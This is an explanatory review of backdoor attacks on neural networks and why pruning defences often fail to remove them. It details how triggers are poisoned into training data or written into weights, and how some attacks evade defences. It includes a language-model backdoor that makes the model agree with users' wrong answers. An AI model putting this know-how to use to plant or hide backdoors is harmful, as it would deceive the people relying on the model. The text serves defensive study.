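# Why pruning alone struggles to remove backdoors from neural networks

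## Backdoors, pruning and how removal is measured

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other property chosen by an attacker. Pruning sets chosen parts of a network to zero without further training. Engineers first used it to reduce the computation needed to run networks, having found that many networks can lose a large share of their parts with little harm to accuracy. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned it into a defence in *Fine-Pruning*. If a backdoor sits in parts that normal inputs never use, a defender can remove it by deleting those parts.

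### How a backdoor gets in

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They began with a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied some of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (a corner that is dark in every ordinary image) and gave the copies a wrong label, so that a 7 with the bright pixel might be labeled 2. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. Training adjusts the network to reproduce whatever labels it is given, and the bright pixel always comes with a wrong label, so the network learns both the ordinary task and the attacker's rule.

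Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 combinations of a true digit and the false digit the attacker wants the network to output. Error on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's. On images with the pixel, the network failed to output the false digit at most 0.09% of the time. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary images won't find the backdoor, because none of them has the pixel. The same attack worked on a detector of American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the clean version.

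The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, used rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, a common benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that means between 50 and 5,000 images. Inserting them need not be hard, because developers collect much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*).

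Wrong labels can reveal an attack to anyone who inspects the data. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering training inputs but leaving their labels correct. The trigger then appears on examples that belong to the attacker's target class, and the network learns to treat it as another sign of that class. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, notes that such attacks usually need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, since an attacker often controls what goes into a dataset but not how it is labelled. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis service, but the service's own tools label it.

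An attacker who supplies the finished model has far more freedom than one who can only add images to a training dataset. Many users pay someone else to train a network, or download one. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, such a supplier may add poisoned data, change the training procedure, or set the network's parameters by hand. The user only chooses the architecture and checks accuracy on held-out clean data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed that a supplier can plant backdoors by editing a trained model's parameters directly, without access to its training data. This matters for pruning because a supplier can influence where in the network the backdoor ends up, while an attacker who only adds images mostly has to accept what training produces.

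### What there is to cut

A neuron in one of these networks takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. For a whole layer $i$, with outputs $a_i$, weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$, that is

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The usual $\phi$ outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so a neuron can be inactive on a given input. A neuron that is almost never active on clean inputs is called a dormant neuron.

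Image networks arrange their neurons in channels. All the neurons in a channel share one small block of weights, called a filter, and each applies it to a different patch of the image. When papers on this subject mention pruning a neuron, they generally mean removing a whole channel, as Liu and colleagues state explicitly. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues, for example, the second layer has 32 channels, each with a filter of 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 weights. Cutting one channel silences 64 neurons and deletes 400 of the layer's 12,800 weights, whereas weights can also be cut one at a time.

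Pruning single weights isn't clearly better or worse than pruning whole channels. It lets a defender remove one influence on a neuron and leave the others alone, which pruning a channel can't do. But there are hundreds of times more weights than channels, and each weight has so small an effect that a defender may not be able to tell which ones matter from a handful of test images.

Either way, the defender chooses a mask $m$, a list with a one for each part to keep and a zero for each part to cut. If $\theta$ are the network's parameters, the pruned network has parameters $\theta \odot m$.

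### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the finished model and perhaps a few clean, correctly labelled examples, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's target class, and often doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, tested defenses with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. The BackdoorBench experiments with retraining allow more data, 5% of the training set. A few pruning methods use only the model's weights and no data.

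The accuracy lost to backdoor removal depends heavily on how much clean data is available. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning (further training on clean data), on networks that had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Results from papers that assume different amounts of clean data are therefore hard to compare.

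### Measuring removal

Researchers who test a defense plant the backdoor themselves, so they have the trigger and can measure things that a real defender can't. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. They also report clean accuracy (benign accuracy in some papers), which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Both measures also apply to language models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, with a backdoor that makes them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The ASR there is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the user's wrong answer, and clean accuracy, about 0.88, is the share of ordinary prompts it answers correctly.

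A low ASR alone is weak evidence that a defense has removed a backdoor. Suppose an attacker wants a ten-class image model to classify every triggered picture as an airplane, and a defense damages the model so badly that it outputs "frog" for everything. The ASR falls to zero, but clean accuracy is only 10% if the classes are equally common. Xu and colleagues insist on a minimum accuracy because a defense could otherwise satisfy any limit on ASR by destroying the model.

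Folding the two numbers into one score doesn't fully cure this. The defense effectiveness rate that Wu and colleagues report is

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}}) + 1\right],$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall in that quantity after the defense. Suppose the backdoored model started with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94%. Leaving it alone scores 0.50. Replacing it with the model that outputs only "frog" scores 0.58.

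A better check is to measure how often the repaired model gives triggered inputs their *true* labels, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy. Robust accuracy and the ASR add up to at most one, and any shortfall is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to neither the true class nor the attacker's target. For example, if the network now classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a warning sign, that input no longer counts towards the ASR, but the network is still not repaired.

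In practice, a repaired model often has a low attack success rate (ASR) but still misclassifies triggered inputs. Dunnett and colleagues tested defenses against 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate, and measured how far each repaired model fell short of classifying triggered inputs correctly, on a scale of 100 where zero means full recovery. After fine-pruning with ten clean images per class, the median ASR was only 6.0%, but the median shortfall was 56.1. With a hundred images per class, the median ASR was higher, at 12.4%, but the shortfall dropped to 36.7 and the loss on clean inputs also shrank. Judging by ASR alone would therefore favor the ten-image repair, even though it was worse on both other measures.

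Clean accuracy can also be misleading. Researchers usually compare the poisoned model's accuracy before and after the defense, but poisoned models may start out slightly less accurate than clean ones, and retraining can raise their accuracy enough to hide the damage from the defense. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran each defense on a control network trained in the same way on practically unpoisoned data. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, fine-pruning raised the poisoned models' accuracy by about 0.2 points but lowered the control networks' accuracy by 1.05 points.

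*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that models with a very low ASR can keep remnants of the backdoor, which an attacker may be able to reactivate later. ASR measures behaviour on one set of triggered inputs at one moment, so a low ASR alone does not show that the backdoor mechanism is gone.

### The aim, and two ways to miss it

With these measures the task of a pruning defense takes a precise form. Write $A$ for clean accuracy. The defender wants a mask $m$ such that

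$$A(\theta) - A(\theta \odot m) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ASR}(\theta \odot m) \le \alpha.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss of clean accuracy the defender will tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable ASR. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a loss of about four points, and Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed when the ASR is at most 5%. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a mask that prunes nothing satisfies the first and one that wrecks the network will often satisfy the second.

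The defender can estimate the first quantity from clean examples but can't measure the second without the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The defender also can't try every mask, because the 32 channels in that one layer of the digit network already allow about 4.3 billion of them. So a pruning method gives each part a score, such as how rarely it is active on clean inputs, and cuts in that order. For those 32 channels, the ranking leaves only 33 masks to consider, from none cut to all cut, and the method can work only if one of them is good.

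Pruning can then fail for two reasons. The first is that **no acceptable mask exists**. If the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs also need, any pruning that removes the backdoor also damages accuracy on clean inputs. A better score won't help, and the defender has to change the weights instead of deleting them. The second is that **an acceptable mask exists but the defender doesn't find it**, either because the score puts neurons that clean inputs need ahead of the backdoor neurons in the pruning order, or because the defender stops pruning at the wrong point. A better score, or better information, would then be enough.

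The choice of when to stop pruning affects results more than published tables show. BackdoorBench sets the cut-off for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a widely used method, using the attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender would not know. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use the attack success rate, the accuracy loss from applying ANP to an otherwise identical model trained without poisoned data rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

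Experiments often don't show which failure occurred. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested a clean-label backdoor in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and pruned one late layer until clean accuracy had dropped by four points. The ASR did not change in three combinations of dataset and network. In the others it fell by at most 28 points, and the two largest falls varied too much between training runs to count as a consistent gain. The paper attributes these results to the trigger being learned by neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs, which would make this a case of the first failure. That is plausible for a clean-label attack. But the experiment pruned only one layer and used only one ranking, from the least to the most active neuron on clean inputs, and a poor ranking could have produced the same results.

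An experimenter who has the trigger can do better by ranking neurons by how strongly they react to it and pruning in that order. If this removes the backdoor with a tolerable loss of accuracy, an acceptable mask exists and the problem was the defender's score. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence for shared neurons, but not proof, because nearly all the possible masks remain untried. The result also depends on whether whole channels or single weights are pruned, since a network may have no acceptable mask over channels but still have one over the weights inside them.

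## How pruning defenses choose what to cut, and where they succeed

A defender who doesn't have the trigger has to rank neurons by an indirect sign of the backdoor. Each score researchers have proposed since 2018 rests on an assumption about what makes a backdoor neuron unusual, and fails when an attack doesn't fit that assumption.

### Activity on clean inputs

Liu and colleagues reasoned that if a network learns a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task, it must have had spare neurons, and the backdoor probably sits in those. They found signs of this in a face recognition network and a speech recognition network, where triggered inputs activated neurons that were almost inactive on clean inputs.

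The defender runs $N$ clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ through the network and gives neuron $k$ a score equal to its average output:

$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_k(x_i).$$

The defender cuts the neuron with the lowest score, measures clean accuracy again, and moves to the next lowest until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer, because pruning there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

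Fine-Pruning (Liu et al., 2018) tested pruning on three backdoored networks: a face recognizer triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognizer triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign classifier triggered by a sticky note. Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which left clean accuracy and the attack success rate unchanged. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell too.

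The ASR collapsed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage points, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because that attack succeeded if the network misread a marked sign in any way.

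When a defender cuts four-fifths of a layer, many of the neurons removed were doing nothing. Unused neurons and backdoor neurons are both quiet on clean inputs, so average activity can't separate them and the defender has to cut both. This is harmless as long as clean inputs need neither. But the defender is relying on clean accuracy to hold up until the backdoor neurons are gone, and can't see when that happens. An attacker can also counter pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs use, as Liu and colleagues themselves demonstrated.

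### Why ordinary compression isn't enough

In 2022, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Quarantine* that ordinary compression doesn't remove backdoors as a side effect, even though pruning most of a layer can remove a backdoor. They used iterative magnitude pruning, a standard compression method that trains a network, deletes the 20% of its remaining weights closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. They assumed the user has no clean data, so every round of training used the same dataset, in which 1% of the images were poisoned.

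Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) both stayed close to their original values until about 90% of the weights were pruned. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy fell more than the ASR, the opposite of what a defender wants. In one small CIFAR-10 network, the ASR was still 94.49% when clean accuracy had fallen to 11.38%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A few more steps of training on the poisoned data weakened this effect.

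A backdoor can therefore survive in a very small share of a network's weights, which compression doesn't delete first. The experiment shows that making a network smaller gives no protection by itself. It doesn't show that a defender with clean images would fail, because the network learned the backdoor again in each round of training. Since the heavily pruned network contains little except the backdoor, Chen and colleagues used it to search for the trigger. For one clean-label attack, a trigger reconstructed from the pruned network had an ASR of 99.8%, against 9.6% for one reconstructed from the full network.

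### Sensitivity to disturbed weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found a sign that could distinguish backdoor neurons from idle ones. They scaled every neuron's weights and biases up or down by small factors, chosen to reduce accuracy on clean images the most. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network under disturbances of the same size. Most of the misclassified images were assigned to the attacker's target class, although none contained a trigger.

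Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean inputs but close to activating, so a modest change to its weights or bias can activate it and push the output towards the target class. Activating an idle neuron that plays no part in the backdoor would not have this effect.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) turns this into a search for a mask. Let $w$ be the weights, $b$ the biases and $L$ the loss on clean images, which is the measure of error that training normally reduces. Let $\delta$ and $\xi$ be the disturbances to weights and biases, none larger than $\epsilon$. The defender looks for

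$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \left[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\right].$$

The first term is small when the pruned network still classifies clean images correctly. The second is small when it still does so under the worst disturbance, which is hard to achieve while sensitive neurons remain. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

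Trying every mask of zeros and ones would take too long, so Wu and Wang let each entry of $m$ be any number from 0 to 1, starting at 1. The method then alternates between adjusting the disturbances to raise the loss and adjusting the mask to lower it. At the end, the defender cuts every neuron whose entry is below a threshold and resets the remaining entries to 1.

ResNet-18, the image network used in most of these experiments, has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. ANP learns one mask entry per neuron, so 500 clean images were enough to learn the mask. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered the ASR by an average of 96.44 points, to 4% or less for every attack, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 points.

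### Sensitivity to changes in the input

A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so some channels in the network must react strongly to it. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses only the network's weights to estimate which channels these are.

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $C$ for which

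$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le C\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the most that the function can magnify a change. Let $F_k^{(l)}$ be the function that takes an image to channel $k$ of layer $l$. Its exact constant is hard to compute, but it has an upper limit, the channel Lipschitz bound:

$$\text{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big) \le \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

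Here $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights of layer $i$, $W_k^{(l)}$ holds the weights of channel $k$ in layer $l$, and $\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch any input. The usual activation function never enlarges a change in its input, so it doesn't increase the bound. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so a defender comparing channels within that layer needs only $\sigma_k = \sigma(W_k^{(l)})$.

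Channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) cuts channel $k$ when

$$\sigma_k > \mu + u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer, and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses.

For example, suppose a layer has ten channels and $u = 2$. If nine channels have a value of 1.0 and one has 4.0, the mean is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9. The threshold is then $1.3 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.1$, so the rule cuts the channel at 4.0. If instead five channels have a value of 1.0 and five have 1.6, the mean is still 1.3, but the standard deviation is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.9, so the rule cuts nothing. A backdoor carried by the five higher channels would remain intact.

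Raising those five channels further wouldn't help, because the threshold would rise with them. In any list of numbers, fewer than one in $1 + u^2$ can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean, so the rule always cuts less than 20% of a layer's channels when $u = 2$ and less than 10% when $u = 3$. It can work only when the backdoor channels are a small minority with unusually high values.

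To check this assumption, the researchers used the trigger. For each channel they computed the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to the channel's output. Writing $t(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger added,

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|F_k(x_i) - F_k(t(x_i))\big\|_2.$$

In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch, most channels with an extreme TAC also had an abnormally high Lipschitz bound. A defender can compute the bound but not the TAC.

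With $u = 3$, CLP lowered the average ASR of seven CIFAR-10 attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while reducing clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It needed no images and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best value of $u$ varies, however. Zheng and colleagues used 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, and found that about 9 was best for VGG-16, another image network, but that value failed on other designs. They recommend 3 to 4 for general use. The margin for error was smallest with a clean-label attack, perhaps because its backdoor channels had less extreme values.

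### Traces of the poisoned training data

The same group proposed two further scores in 2022. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked at the values that neurons produce just before the activation function. For a typical neuron, these values form a single bell-shaped hump across the training set. For a backdoor neuron they form two, a large hump from clean images and a small one from triggered images. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the assumed distribution is

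$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal N(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ are far apart for backdoor neurons and nearly equal for all others.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the two humps without knowing which images are poisoned. The defender rescales each neuron's values to a variance of one and computes their differential entropy $h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, which measures how spread out a distribution $p$ is. Among distributions with the same variance, a single bell curve has the highest entropy, so two humps give a lower value. The defender then cuts the neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the layer's mean.

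A defender who has only the finished model can use its batch normalization layers. These rescale each channel with a mean and variance recorded during training, and if the training data was poisoned, the record mixes both humps. The defender measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ again on a few clean images and compares them with the recorded $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

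$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is zero when the two agree. The defender cuts channels whose $D_k$ is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean.

On CIFAR-10, pruning by this comparison with 500 clean images left seven attacks with success rates between 0.6% and 7.0% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point each time. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. The method did worse on Tiny ImageNet against Refool, an attack whose triggers imitate reflections. Its success rate fell only from 80.6% to 23.8%.

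Zheng and colleagues state that both scores work only when the assumption about the two humps holds. The batch normalization score should also weaken as the poisoning rate falls, and their main tests used a rate of 10%. Suppose the trigger raises a neuron's mean value by five standard deviations and leaves its spread unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 10%, $D_k$ is about 0.28. At 1% it is about 0.012, which a defender could easily mistake for the error from estimating a mean on a few images.

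### Erasing the ordinary task first

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, expose the backdoor by deliberately damaging the model. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) has three steps:

1. Train the network in reverse on clean images, changing all its weights to *increase* its error, until it does no better than guessing. None of these images has the trigger, so this mostly destroys the ordinary task and leaves the backdoor alone. The damaged model tends to output the attacker's target class for everything, which tells the defender what the target is.
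2. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and recover as much clean accuracy as possible by scaling whole filters. Each filter gets one number between 0 and 1, and the defender solves $\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} L(m \odot \hat\theta)$ on the same clean images.
3. Go back to the original network and cut the filters whose numbers ended up below a threshold.

The recovery step has to make coarser adjustments than the damaging step. If it could adjust every weight, it would reverse the damage and reveal nothing about the backdoor. Li and colleagues describe the coarse recovery as forcing the network to reuse its backdoor neurons for clean features. A simpler interpretation is that the backdoor filters now push every image towards the target class, so turning them down is one of the few ways left to reduce the error. Recovery without the initial damage did not lower the ASR. The full procedure also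 had little effect on the backdoor when both steps adjusted single neurons or both adjusted whole filters.

With 500 clean images, RNP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of twelve CIFAR-10 attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%, while average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. It removed a BadNets backdoor by cutting 41 neurons, under 1% of the network's neurons, which lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.20%. ANP cut 94 neurons for a similar result. RNP did much better than ANP against an attack that makes the internal features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. ANP left that attack with an ASR of 74.75% and reduced accuracy to 81.97%, whereas RNP lowered the ASR to 1.80% and kept accuracy at 90.93%.

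Li and colleagues report that RNP works poorly at poisoning rates of 1% or less, and on compact networks such as EfficientNet, where it reduces accuracy too much. More clean data can also make it worse. For two attacks with triggers that cover the whole image, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the defender's clean data grew to 10% of the training set. The researchers suspect that more thorough unlearning caused RNP to prune clean neurons by mistake.

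Another method combines this kind of unlearning with the size of each filter. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so a large filter is normally a useful one. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, observed that most backdoor filters are larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would justify. With $w_k$ for the size of filter $k$, they minimize

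$$L(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_k w_k\, m_k,$$

which shrinks large filters unless clean images need them. This was enough against BadNets and against WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. It was not enough against two attacks called DFST and LIRA, which can leave backdoor filters so small that they are hard to tell from redundant ones. The full method therefore suppresses the clean neurons before applying the penalty, and separately protects filters that matter most for clean accuracy.

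### Learning a mask together with its opposite

Most of these methods keep or cut each channel according to whether it serves the ordinary task or the backdoor task. Dunnett and colleagues allow most channels to serve both, and look for a smaller set that can be divided between the two tasks. They learn a mask that should remove the backdoor, together with an inverse mask that should remove the ordinary task and keep the backdoor.

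Each channel has a pruning value $a$ and a selection value $s$, both between 0 and 1. With $S(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and a scaling constant $k$, the channel's entries in the mask and the inverse mask are

$$m = S\big(k(a - \tfrac12)\big) + s\,S\big(k(\tfrac12 - a)\big), \qquad \bar m = S\big(k(\tfrac12 - a)\big) + s\,S\big(k(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

When $k$ is large, each $S$ term is close to 0 or 1. If $s$ is near 1, both entries are near 1, so both masks keep the channel. If $s$ is near 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other cuts it, and $a$ determines which. A penalty on $s$ pushes more channels toward being kept by only one mask.

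The defender still lacks triggered images, so the method creates substitutes. It alters each clean image until the full network's prediction changes and the inverse-masked network gives the same new prediction. The inverse mask has removed the parts that only the ordinary task needs, so an alteration that works on both networks probably acts through the backdoor. The method then adjusts the masks so that the pruned network gives the original prediction on the altered images, and repeats the process. This relies on the alterations having an effect similar to the real trigger's. In the tests, the ASR after pruning was lower when more of the altered images landed in the attacker's target class, but a defender can't check how many do without knowing that class.

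Over their 288 test cases, the median ASR after pruning was 5.6% with two clean images per class, 4.7% with ten and 4.2% with a hundred. The masks also restored the correct labels of triggered images better than any other pruning method in the comparison. But they reduced clean accuracy more than the others did, with median drops of 17.3, 9.8 and 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The masks worked less well against some attacks, including Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the image. In a small trial on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they cut the ASR of two attacks to below 7% but left a third at 67% or more.

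The older scores did far worse in this comparison than in the papers that introduced them. With ten clean images per class, the median ASR was 25.2% after ANP and 80.6% after RNP. Both had a median accuracy loss of zero, which suggests that in many cases they cut too little. If so, a good mask may have existed that they failed to find. The choice of tests explains part of the gap for RNP. Half of the test cases used compact networks and a third used a poisoning rate of 1%, so two-thirds involved at least one limitation of RNP that Li and colleagues had already reported.

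### Twelve attacks on the same network

A comparison by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, avoids those two difficulties. They tested defenses against twelve published attacks, then built their own attack, Grond, to evade those defenses. The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for every attack, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. ANP and RNP used clean images amounting to 1% of the training data, and CLP used none. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

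| Attack | No defense | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1 / 100 | 91.6 / 1.1 | 89.0 / 49.0 | 84.0 / 13.8 |
| Blend | 94.4 / 100 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 90.3 / 0.5 | 94.6 / 58.0 |
| WaNet | 93.6 / 99.4 | 91.1 / 0.5 | 91.5 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.2 |
| IAD | 92.9 / 97.1 | 92.8 / 0.7 | 92.2 / 0.7 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| AdvDoor | 94.0 / 100 | 91.5 / 28.8 | 89.2 / 6.1 | 90.2 / 44.6 |
| Bpp | 94.2 / 99.9 | 93.0 / 3.0 | 93.4 / 1.9 | 92.2 / 5.8 |
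| LC | 94.3 / 100 | 91.0 / 24.4 | 91.0 / 0.4 | 82.7 / 33.6 |
| Narcissus | 93.6 / 99.6 | 89.8 / 49.2 | 93.2 / 97.8 | 91.1 / 94.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 92.7 / 99.7 | 86.5 / 67.7 | 92.5 / 99.6 | 78.6 / 1.6 |
| SSDT | 93.7 / 90.3 | 93.9 / 0.6 | 93.7 / 1.2 | 94.0 / 3.3 |
| DFST | 95.2 / 100 | 94.6 / 3.7 | 92.4 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 12.7 |
| DFBA | 89.0 / 100 | 89.0 / 9.6 | 89.0 / 9.6 | 89.0 / 0.9 |

If a backdoor counts as removed at an ASR of 5% or less, pruning succeeded in 19 of these 36 combinations. In 17 of those 19, clean accuracy fell by no more than four points.

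All three methods removed WaNet (whose trigger is a warp too slight for people to notice), IAD (whose trigger differs from image to image) and SSDT (whose trigger works only on images from chosen classes). Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger which changes the image very little needs stronger features inside the network to work, which may explain why WaNet is so easy to prune. They also measured the TAC of 512 neurons in each backdoored model and found some with far higher values than in a clean model. Scores based on outliers should do well against attacks that leave such neurons. DFBA is an extreme case, because its attacker writes the backdoor by hand into a single neuron per layer. Every method cut its success rate to below 10% and lost almost no accuracy.

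BadNets is the oldest and simplest of the twelve attacks, but pruning defenses had uneven results against it. ANP removed it, CLP left it working on about half of triggered images, and RNP lowered accuracy by nine points without quite removing it. The paper that introduced CLP reported an ASR of 1.38% for the same attack on the same type of network. It used a poisoning rate of 10%, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since its reported ASR for this attack never exceeded 6.4% at rates from 1% to 10%. Details of the trigger and the training run evidently matter, so a single published figure for a defense is weak evidence of how it will do on the next model.

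Success on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over reliably to other data. Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran CLP on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where WaNet's ASR was still 99.8% after pruning. On German traffic signs, it was 18.1%.

Pruning struggled most against Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and Adap-Blend is designed to make triggered and clean images produce similar activations in the network's internal layers. CLP barely changed either model, so their backdoor channels evidently didn't have outlying bounds. ANP reduced the Adap-Blend model's accuracy by six points but still left an ASR of 67.7%. RNP removed the Adap-Blend backdoor, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%.

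That loss could mean that Adap-Blend uses neurons the model also needs to classify clean images, or that RNP pruned the wrong neurons. Li and colleagues had removed the same attack with the same method and lost less than two points of accuracy, so an acceptable mask existed for their model. But their backdoor was weaker before pruning, with an ASR of 71.9% compared with 99.7% for Xu, Liu and colleagues. The stronger backdoor may have depended on more of the neurons needed for clean images.

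## When the same neurons serve clean inputs and the backdoor

The simplest way for a backdoor to become tied to the ordinary task is for both to use the same neurons. There may then be no set of neurons that can be pruned to remove the backdoor while keeping acceptable accuracy on clean inputs. Although shared neurons are easy to define, they are hard to observe, because failed pruning alone doesn't prove that neurons are shared.

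### A network with three hidden neurons

Take a network that sorts images into two classes, A and B. Its last three neurons have outputs $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and it decides by the margin

$$z = -h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3.$$

The network predicts class B when the margin is positive and class A when it is negative. A clean image of A gives $h = (2, 0, 0)$ and a clean image of B gives $(0, 2, 0)$, so $h_3$ is dormant on clean images.

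The attacker wants the network to answer B when an image of A contains the trigger. One backdoored network uses a separate neuron for this, and the trigger raises $h_3$ from 0 to 1. Another uses a shared neuron, and the trigger raises $h_2$ to 3 without changing $h_3$. Both networks give triggered images of A a margin of +1 and behave identically on clean images.

| Input | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Margin | Margin with $h_3$ cut | Margin with $h_2$ cut |
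|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (2, 0, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Clean B | (0, 2, 0) | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Triggered A, separate neuron | (2, 0, 1) | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Triggered A, shared neuron | (2, 3, 0) | +1 | +1 | −2 |

When the backdoor has a separate neuron, cutting $h_3$ removes it without reducing accuracy on clean images. When the backdoor shares a neuron with class B, cutting $h_2$ removes it but leaves clean images of B with a margin of 0, so the network can't classify them. No other mask does better, because any mask that keeps $h_2$ also keeps the backdoor, and any mask that cuts $h_2$ leaves the network unable to classify B. A defender who ranks neurons by activity on clean images would cut $h_3$ first in both networks, which leaves the backdoor in place in the second.

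Halving the output of $h_2$ is an easy way to remove the shared backdoor without pruning. Triggered images of A then have a margin of −0.5 and clean images of B a margin of +1, so the network classifies both correctly. Pruning can't halve an output, because a mask either keeps a neuron or cuts it. ANP and RNP use fractional mask values during their search, but they also end by keeping or cutting each neuron.

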